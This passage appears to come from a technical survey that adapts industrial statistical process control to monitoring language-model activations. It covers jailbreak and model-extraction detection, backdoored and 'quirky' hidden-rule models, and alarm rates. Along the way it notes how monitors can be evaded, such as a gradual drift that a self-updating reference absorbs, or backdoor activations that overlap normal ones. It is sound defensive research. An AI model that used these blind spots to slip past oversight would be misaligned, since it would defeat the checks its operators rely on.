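Averaging over a few recent tokens reduces noise without waiting for the end of the response. *TERM* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, averages hidden states (activations) over at most the last eight tokens when it analyses their direction. For independent tokens, an eight-token average has the same variance as an exponentially weighted average with *w* = 0.22. With φ = 0.5, the variance of the eight-token average is about 2.5 times as large, so a limit derived for independent tokens would be too low.

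The prompt can also serve as the reference for its response. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, pool the hidden states of the prompt and response tokens, then count the prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour is another prompt token. For a prompt of 200 tokens and a response of 50, the count averages about 160 if the tokens are labelled at random and reaches 200 if the two groups are completely separate. A high count suggests that the response differs from its prompt, which may indicate an unsupported claim. The method was competitive with other two-sample tests at detecting such claims and machine-written text.

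The theoretical limit for the nearest-neighbour count comes from randomly relabelling tokens as prompt or response, which treats them as exchangeable. Neighbouring tokens in a text are often similar, so even a normal prompt may have enough nearest neighbours within itself to exceed that limit. Counts from normal prompt–response pairs would give a safer alarm limit.

### Reference trajectories for batches

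Many factories make products in batches, and the normal range of a measurement changes during each run. A reactor temperature of 80 °C may be routine thirty minutes into a run, when the reactor is heating, but a sign of trouble at ninety minutes, when it should be cooling. A single normal region for all times would have to include 80 °C, so it would miss the fault.

Engineers instead compute the average trajectory of good batches and subtract it from each new one. If 10 variables are each measured 50 times, a batch becomes one vector of 500 deviations, and the engineer fits PCA across batches. T² detects a batch that varies in the usual way but too much, and SPE detects one whose pattern over time is unusual. To judge an unfinished batch, the engineer must estimate the remaining measurements, for example by assuming that the current deviations will persist.

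Batches also run at different speeds, so engineers align them before comparing them. They may replace clock time with a measure of progress, such as the fraction of raw material consumed. They may also use dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses parts of a batch until its trajectory matches the reference as closely as possible.

For text this remains an analogy, since no published study seems to have fitted such a reference trajectory to language-model activations. *TrajGuard* comes closest. It follows activations token by token as the model writes, but it compares every token with the same harmless and malicious regions, fitted to instruction tokens, regardless of the token's position in the response.

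Aligning texts would be harder than aligning chemical batches. The fiftieth token may be part of the introduction in one answer and the final word in another. Relative position, such as halfway through, is unknown until the answer ends. Landmarks such as the end of the prompt or the start of each turn are available immediately, but they are sparse. Time warping could match tokens with similar activations, but an alignment that is too flexible might remove the departure the monitor is supposed to detect. Each conversation would also count as only one reference example, so even after reducing each activation to ten scores, a vector of 500 deviations would need hundreds of conversations.

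### Testing a batch of prompts together

A batch can also be a group of separate prompts, in which case a two-sample test compares the distribution of recent prompts with a normal reference. Suppose 5% of 1,500 prompts come from attackers, and these attacks average two standard deviations from normal along some direction. Single attacks would rarely raise an alarm, but the batch average shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. For the T² of the batch average, the squared shift is 0.1² × 1,500 = 15.

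*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies this idea to a model's hidden states. It responds to evidence that jailbreaks refined over many attempts evade even the strongest defences that inspect one prompt at a time. The test needs an attack-free reference and learns which activation features distinguish the new batch from it. On a dataset of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

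The jailbreaks formed two groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in some kind of scaffolding, which differed from normal in nearly perpendicular directions. If the groups are equally large and equally far from normal, the squared shift of their combined average is half that of either group alone. A test that looks for local differences in the distribution can avoid this loss.

Learned tests need careful calibration because a flexible method will find some difference between any two finite samples. In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) train a small set of Gaussian bumps to model where the inspected data are denser or sparser than the reference. They then repeat the whole training on many samples redrawn from anomaly-free data. The p-value depends on how the result for the inspected data ranks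 among the anomaly-free results. Using only a few bumps limits how much chance variation the method can fit, which makes rare anomalies easier to detect.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured how large a share of a batch the attackers must contribute. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a service many ordinary-looking queries and uses the answers to train a copy of its model. Liu and colleagues represented each query with a separate sentence encoder, not with the activations of the model under attack. They compared batches by maximum mean discrepancy:

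MMD² = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between them

The average is zero when both batches come from the same distribution. Unlike a T² on averages, this measure also responds to changes in the distribution that don't affect its mean. The limit was the 95th percentile of the values from comparisons between normal batches. The table gives the average results for 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, with 1,500 queries per batch.

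| Score | False alarms | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% |

The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is far below the nominal 5%, probably because Liu and colleagues averaged each new batch's score over 20 reference batches but set the limit from single comparisons, which vary more. Averaging in both steps would bring the rate closer to 5% and should also detect more attacks. At 0.3%, a service with a million prompts a day would have about two false alarms a day among its 667 batches. But the normal test queries were a random 20% of the same collection that supplied the reference. Live traffic varies by hour and season, so the rate in real use could be much higher.

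### Drift in a deployed classifier

Banf and Steinhagen (2022), in *Supervising The Supervisor*, built a drift monitor for a network that inspects steel surfaces. The monitor is meant to detect new types of defect that the network misses, so it examines only images classified as "non-defect". It scores their penultimate-layer activations with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high outlier scores to points isolated after few splits. The monitor raises an alarm if an image's score is more than 3.5 median absolute deviations from the median of the training scores.

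One of their datasets had six kinds of defect and no images of sound steel, so in each of five experiments they let one defect stand for "non-defect", trained the network to distinguish it from another, and used the remaining four as new defects. The network classified between 36% and 82% of the new defects as "non-defect". The monitor flagged 77% to 100% of these errors, and 95% on average. The monitor typically performed poorly when the penultimate layer had only 8 neurons instead of 1,024.

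The same experiments add evidence that training images make a poor reference. Banf and Steinhagen tested whether outlier scores had the same distribution for training images and new images of the same "non-defect" class. The test rejected this in all five experiments, with p-values of about 10⁻⁵ or less, although nothing had drifted. A drift alarm based on the test would therefore have gone off from the first day. The scores of new defects differed even more from those of the training images.

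They recommend inspecting the flagged images when their number grows, and retraining the network if a new defect is confirmed. A control chart can set the threshold for that growth. If held-out images give a 1% false-alarm rate and the plant inspects 1,000 images a day, about 10 flags a day are normal and the three-standard-deviation limit is about 19. A new defect in 2% of images, 60% of which the network misses, would add about 11 flags a day, usually pushing the total above the limit.

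### Updating the reference

The reference can become outdated even when nothing is wrong. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural prompts change significantly over time and differ between user groups and regions. With enough data, a test detects even trivial changes. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations, measured in standard errors of the average and then squared, is only 0.6 for 1,500 prompts but 400 for a million.

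Updating the reference automatically would stop these alarms, and moving-window PCA does this by refitting the components to recent data. But updating can also hide a slow fault. Suppose the monitor moves its reference mean 10% of the way towards the new data each day, while the process drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a day. The gap between them settles at 0.5 standard deviations, even though the process moves by five over 100 days. An attacker who changes traffic gradually could exploit this.

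*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) keeps the reference fixed during Phase II so that new observations can't change what counts as normal. To allow for harmless drift, the engineer specifies a region of acceptable values in advance, and the monitor estimates the probability that the process is still inside it. For activations, the engineer would have to set this region by testing how far the mean can move before the model's behaviour or the monitor's detection rate deteriorates.

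Ross also considers processes that continue after an alarm, such as a hospital that can't close while it improves. For these, the monitor estimates the probability that the process is currently in control, which can rise again after a recovery. A MEWMA chart recovers more crudely. With *w* = 0.1, it takes 22 normal observations to lose 90% of the effect of a past shift, so an operator may prefer to reset it once the cause is gone.

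After a model update, the operator can run stored normal prompts through the new model and refit the mean, the components and the limits, again using separate prompts for the limits. If usage has changed legitimately, for example because a service has opened in another country, the stored prompts no longer represent normal traffic, and the operator has to repeat Phase I with new, checked prompts. The operator can also keep the old prompts, run them through each new model and count the false alarms they raise under the new limits.

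## What an alarm means: finding its source and judging whether it is a fault

An alarm alone doesn't show what caused it or whether anything is wrong. Process engineers can often trace an alarm to a few sensors, although the usual methods sometimes pick the wrong ones. Tracing is harder with activations because their coordinates have no agreed meaning. In experiments on language models, some bad behaviour left activations looking normal, and some harmless changes made them look unusual.

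### From an alarm to a list of suspects

The engineer first checks whether the alarm reflects a real change. NIST's *Remedial actions*, which covers instruments that measure reference objects, recommends repeating the measurements to tell a chance event from a permanent change. The engineer only has to discard the measurement if the alarm came from chance, a setup mistake, or a recording error, but wear or dirt needs a lasting correction.

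The next clue is which chart raised the alarm. According to *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring* (Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde, 2000), a high T² with a normal SPE means the PCA model still holds but the process is too far from its usual centre. A high SPE means something has happened that the model doesn't describe, presumably because it never happened in the reference data.

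The engineer then draws a contribution plot, which divides the statistic among the sensors. For SPE, the contribution of sensor *i* is its squared residual, eᵢ². For T², a common definition is

contribution of sensor *i* = (xᵢ − mᵢ) × (t₁v₁ᵢ/λ₁ + … + tₖvₖᵢ/λₖ)

where v₁ᵢ is the *i*-th entry of the eigenvector v₁. The contributions add up to T², though some can be negative. Point B, the extreme but well-proportioned observation from the three-measurement example, has a T² of 12.25. Its three measurements contribute 5.5, 5.4 and 1.4.

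Finally, the engineer plots the suspect sensor's readings next to its normal trajectory. The plot shows whether the readings were high or low and whether they drifted or jumped. Westerhuis and colleagues add that seeing the raw readings helps convince engineers and operators.

Analysts can divide T² in more than one way. Bersimis and colleagues regard a method that splits it into independent parts as the most valuable, but the parts depend on the order in which the analyst considers the variables. In the earlier two-measurement example, the sample with averages of 75 and 11 has a T² of about 94. If the analyst starts with x1, it accounts for about 4, and x2, judged by its relationship to x1, accounts for the other 90. If the analyst starts with x2, the shares are reversed. The sample breaks the usual relationship between x1 and x2, but the analyst can't tell from the data which variable is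 responsible.

### Smearing

A sensor with no fault can also have a large contribution. Suppose two measurements normally rise and fall together, so the one retained direction is (1, 1)/√2. The first sensor then develops an offset of 2, while the second stays at its mean. The deviation is (2, 0), its reconstruction is (1, 1), and the residual is (1, −1). Both sensors contribute 1 to SPE, so they appear equally responsible.

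PCA reconstructs every reading from the same few scores, so an error in one sensor changes the reconstructed values of the others. This effect is called smearing. In an example by Westerhuis and colleagues, a heating jacket's temperature and pressure jumped halfway through a batch, and a related coil temperature had large residuals even though it stayed on target.

With only one residual direction, SPE contributions contain no information about the source. In the three-measurement example, that direction is (1, −2, 2)/3, so every residual is a multiple of it and the contributions are always in the ratio 1:4:4. Point A's residual of (0.2, −0.4, 0.4) could come from an error of 1.8 in the first measurement, −0.9 in the second or 0.9 in the third.

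Some sensors also have large residuals in normal operation. Westerhuis and colleagues therefore compare each contribution with a control limit from the reference data. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) does the same, attributing the alarm to a component when its contribution exceeds a chosen quantile of its in-control values. These limits correct for sensors that are always noisy, but not for smearing, which can push a healthy sensor's contribution over its limit.

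### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin proposed measuring how much the statistic falls when the engineer replaces one sensor's reading with the value that minimises the statistic. For SPE, this reconstruction-based contribution is

RBCᵢ = eᵢ² / (1 − v₁ᵢ² − … − vₖᵢ²)

The denominator is the SPE that an error of size 1 in sensor *i* would produce by itself. Dividing by it corrects for PCA absorbing more of an error in some sensors than in others.

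Suppose a model of three sensors retains one direction, (6, 3, 2)/7, and the first sensor has an error of 7 while the other two are at their means.

| Sensor | Residual | Ordinary contribution | Reconstruction-based contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 1.86 | 3.45 | 13.00 |
| 2 | −2.57 | 6.61 | 8.10 |
| 3 | −1.71 | 2.94 | 3.20 |

The ordinary contribution is largest for sensor 2, but the reconstruction-based contribution is largest for sensor 1, because correcting that sensor's reading removes the whole SPE of 13. Sensor 2 still has a reconstruction-based contribution of 8.1, so some smearing remains.

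Alcala and Qin proved that if only one sensor deviates from its mean, no other sensor has a larger reconstruction-based contribution, which is not guaranteed for ordinary contributions. But the proof allows ties, and in the two-sensor example both sensors have a contribution of 2. Either lowering the first reading to 0 or raising the second to 2 would restore the normal relationship, so no method based on the residual can identify which sensor deviated.

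The proof also ignores normal variation in the other sensors. In their six-sensor simulation, which included this variation, ordinary SPE contributions identified the faulty sensor in 78.3% of the faults that SPE detected, and reconstruction-based contributions identified it in 90.9%. Reconstruction-based contributions to the combined index reached 97.9%.

The advantage disappears when several sensors fail together. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, simulated faults in two of six sensors. Ordinary SPE contributions identified both faulty sensors in at most 7% of cases. Reconstruction-based contributions did better, but picking the sensors furthest from their means worked best. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend using contributions only when the principal components have a sound physical interpretation.

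Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, similarly found, with up to 1,000 variables, that checking each variable's deviation was usually at least as reliable as the multivariate methods. However, they simulated faults by pushing chosen variables away from their normal values until an alarm sounded, which favours this check. The check would reveal little about the sample with averages of 75 and 11, where each average was only two standard deviations from its centre.

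### Coordinates without meanings

Smearing is a smaller problem when only one coordinate of an activation is faulty. The faulty coordinate's share of SPE equals the denominator in the formula above, which averages 1 − *k*/*p* over all coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and 50 retained components, that average is about 99%.

But knowing that coordinate 2,071 caused an alarm doesn't help an operator who doesn't know what that coordinate represents. Networks also tend to represent information in combinations of coordinates, so a real departure usually changes many of them slightly.

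One alternative is to divide the alarm among layers. The layerwise monitor of Min and colleagues is a T² with one measurement per layer, so the same contribution formulas apply. Scores from different layers are correlated, which can cause smearing. Even if the contributions identify the correct layer, they show only the depth at which the activation became unusual, not why it did.

Another alternative is to use the direction of a known fault. Alcala and Qin point out that a reconstruction-based contribution can be calculated along any such direction, not just along a sensor's axis. For activations, an engineer could estimate the average shift that a known attack causes and calculate how much of an alarm's T² or SPE that shift explains. This doesn't require individual coordinates to have meanings, but it requires examples of the attack and can't explain new attacks.

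Sparse autoencoders replace the coordinates with learned features, which researchers hope will more often have a recognisable meaning. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such features in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. One of their scores counts the active features that were never active on the trusted examples, so an alarm comes with a list of new features that a reviewer could try to interpret. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score had an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The researchers used the features only for detection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the list would lead a reviewer to the cause.

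An operator could also look for the source in the prompt by removing one sentence at a time and recomputing the score. This applies reconstruction to readable text. It is limited because an instruction may be unusual only in combination with another. *ABIGX* (2023) raises the same objection to fault-diagnosis methods that treat the variables of a nonlinear model independently.

### Testing detectors on "quirky" models

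To test whether unusual activations indicate bad behaviour, researchers need a model whose bad behaviour they know in advance. Johnston and his co-authors at the research group EleutherAI trained language models, which they call quirky, to answer correctly when the prompt names a character like "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it names one like "Bob". A typical question is whether the character thinks a city's population is greater than some number. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer.

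The detectors were fitted only to Alice prompts. In an earlier version of the task, a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name, so the new version used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. A good detector would accept the harder questions and new Alice names as normal and flag only the Bob prompts. Adding the names made detection harder on most tasks.

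Online detectors learned only from the trusted examples, which a monitor must do to catch a new kind of behaviour the first time it occurs. Offline detectors also had access to the unlabelled test prompts and could look for patterns that distinguished some of these prompts from the rest. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the tasks for two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
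|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares densities around nearby points | Online | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor on the estimated effects of attention heads | Online | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing the question | Online | 0.51 | – |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Quantum entropy uses a Mahalanobis-type distance that gives extra weight to directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. The method suits this task because all the Bob prompts for a task follow the same rule, so their activations may move in a common direction. If every anomaly were different, the unlabelled test data would help less.

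The detectors in the third row used each attention head's estimated effect on the model's choice between "yes" and "no". Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. These detectors sometimes worked where detectors using activations failed. On Mistral, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.96 on these effects and 0.51 on activations. But on average across tasks, combining effects and activations did not improve detection.

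Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the top principal components, which makes it essentially T², also didn't help. In EleutherAI's first report on these experiments, the restricted version had an average AUROC of 0.80 on Mistral, compared with 0.87 for the full distance. The later paper gives 0.82 for the full distance.

The overall averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, each value is the average AUROC of detectors fitted to single layers.

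| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, several tasks | 0.86–0.90 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.92–1.00 |
| City populations | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| City hemispheres | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
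| Science questions | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Combining the layers raised Llama's Mahalanobis AUROC to at least 0.96 on every arithmetic task, but the AUROC stayed between 0.37 and 0.54 on the other tasks.

### Why detection failed on some tasks

Some of Llama's poor results arose because the model hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob. This happened on hemispheres, sentence relations and science questions, where the detectors had little to detect.

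EleutherAI measured this with a quirkiness coefficient based on the loss, which is higher when the model considers an answer less likely. For Alice prompts, the researchers subtracted the loss on Alice's answers from the loss on Bob's, and for Bob prompts they did the reverse. The coefficient is the smaller of the two differences, so it is positive only if the model favours the right character's answers in both contexts. Higher coefficients correlated with better detection on Llama, and less strongly on Mistral.

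There were exceptions. The detector can miss a real difference in behaviour. Llama learned both behaviours on city populations and sentiment, but the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on both tasks. The detector can also respond to a difference in activations that hardly affects the answers. On Mistral, modular addition had a low coefficient, but the distance still separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts well.

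The separation of the two groups of activations explained the results better:

separation = squared distance between the Alice and Bob means / total variance

In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well at a separation below 0.01, and few did badly above 0.1.

The dilution described earlier can produce a similar pattern. Suppose the activations have 1,000 directions, each with variance 1, and Bob's mean is shifted along one of them. A separation of 0.01 is a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations. This would be obvious on a chart of that direction, but it adds only 10 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC of the distance is about 0.56. At a separation of 0.1, the shift adds 100 and the AUROC is about 0.93. The activations may therefore differ between Alice and Bob even when the Mahalanobis distance does not reveal it.

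An operator can't calculate the separation in advance, because doing so requires examples of the bad behaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs and found only weak correlations. The variance of the outputs, which can be calculated without labelled examples, explained about a fifth of the variation in separation.

EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority. The tasks were artificial, and two models are too few to show whether detection generally gets harder as models become more capable.

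### Unusual but harmless, harmful but usual

Li, Alcala and colleagues, in *Generalized Reconstruction-Based Contributions for Output-Relevant Fault Diagnosis*, report that even in factories, many PCA alarms don't lead to lower product quality, partly because automatic controls compensate for the disturbance. They therefore focus on faults that affect the output. This requires measurements of quality to relate to the sensor readings. For a language model, that would mean labelling responses as good or bad.

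The quirky models let us test whether the Mahalanobis distance responds to wrong answers, because on some questions Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice. On Mistral, its AUROC was 0.83 where the two agree and 0.79 where they disagree. If it responded to wrong answers, it would work better where they disagree, so it must respond to the context or to the way the model reaches its answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. This is useful for finding a hidden rule, but many of the alarms will concern correct answers.

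Harmless novelty can also look more unusual than bad behaviour. In the science task, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The normal test prompts therefore differed from the trusted ones in a way unrelated to Bob, which may explain why the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on both models. On the population task, EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations at one layer and found that Bob prompts differed from Alice prompts along the first principal component, while hard questions differed from easy ones along the second. T² adds the two departures together, so its value doesn't show which of them is a problem.

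A fault can also produce activations inside the normal region, as when a model answers an ordinary question falsely or an encoder gives a faulty input the same activation as a normal one. EleutherAI also tested the Mahalanobis distance on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier mislabel them. The AUROC was about 0.8 at some layers of an ordinary classifier, but no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist such changes.

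The fault may already be in the reference set, as with the backdoored models whose clean and triggered activations overlapped. A model that flatters every user would be another example, because flattery would be part of its normal behaviour. In control-chart terms it would be in control, like the machine that consistently drills its holes two millimetres too wide. Finding this kind of fault requires specifying good behaviour and testing the model's answers against it.

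An adversary, unlike a worn machine, may adapt to the monitor, so detection rates measured on past attacks may not hold for future ones.

### How many alarms are real

Even when harmful inputs do look unusual, most alarms can be false if harmful inputs are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful prompts and raises false alarms on 15% of harmless ones, roughly what Min and colleagues achieved on backdoors. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a million prompts contain 1,000 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 950 of them. It also raises about 149,850 false alarms, so only about 0.6% of the alarms are real. In general,

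share of alarms that are real = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of harmful prompts.

At the same detection rate, about 9% of the alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and half would be real if it were just under 0.1%. A stricter alarm limit also lowers the detection rate, so an operator usually can't reach 50% by changing the limit alone.

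The formula also shows why results from balanced test sets are misleading. About 90% of LatentBiopsy's alarms were correct when the test set had equal numbers of harmful and ordinary prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1% of alarms would be correct.

### Using alarms to trigger further checks

A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm triggers only a further check that uses few resources. Johnston and colleagues suggest using anomaly scores this way, to select cases for deeper investigation. In the example, the monitor sends about 150,800 of the million prompts to the next check and lets the other 85% through.

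Suppose the next check is a trained classifier that detects 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the monitor's. It would flag 855 harmful prompts and about 1,500 harmless ones among the monitor's alarms, so 36% of the remaining alarms would be real. At 30 seconds each, people could review them in about 20 hours, while reviewing all of the monitor's alarms would take more than 1,250 hours. Running the classifier on every prompt without the monitor would catch 900 harmful prompts instead of 855, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

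The monitor's and classifier's errors may not be independent, because a harmless prompt in an unfamiliar language could trigger both. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, only about 10% of the remaining alarms would be real. An operator should therefore measure the classifier's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that have triggered the monitor.

The further check also has to use new information. In a factory, repeating a measurement can show that the first result was due to chance, because each measurement has new random error. But running the same prompt through the same network again produces essentially the same activation and the same alarm. Reading the prompt, applying a classifier trained on labelled harm, or examining the response can add information the monitor didn't have.

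This arrangement is enough when the operator can check about 15% of the traffic, finish the check before any harm occurs, and tolerate the cases that the monitor misses. It works less well if the alarm blocks the response, because about one harmless prompt in seven would then go unanswered. Neither approach catches the 50 harmful prompts that never raised an alarm. If any of these could cause serious damage, the operator needs another safeguard that covers every prompt. Johnston and colleagues similarly judge that anomaly detection may be effective in low-stakes applications but probably needs better detectors and better tests before high-stakes use.
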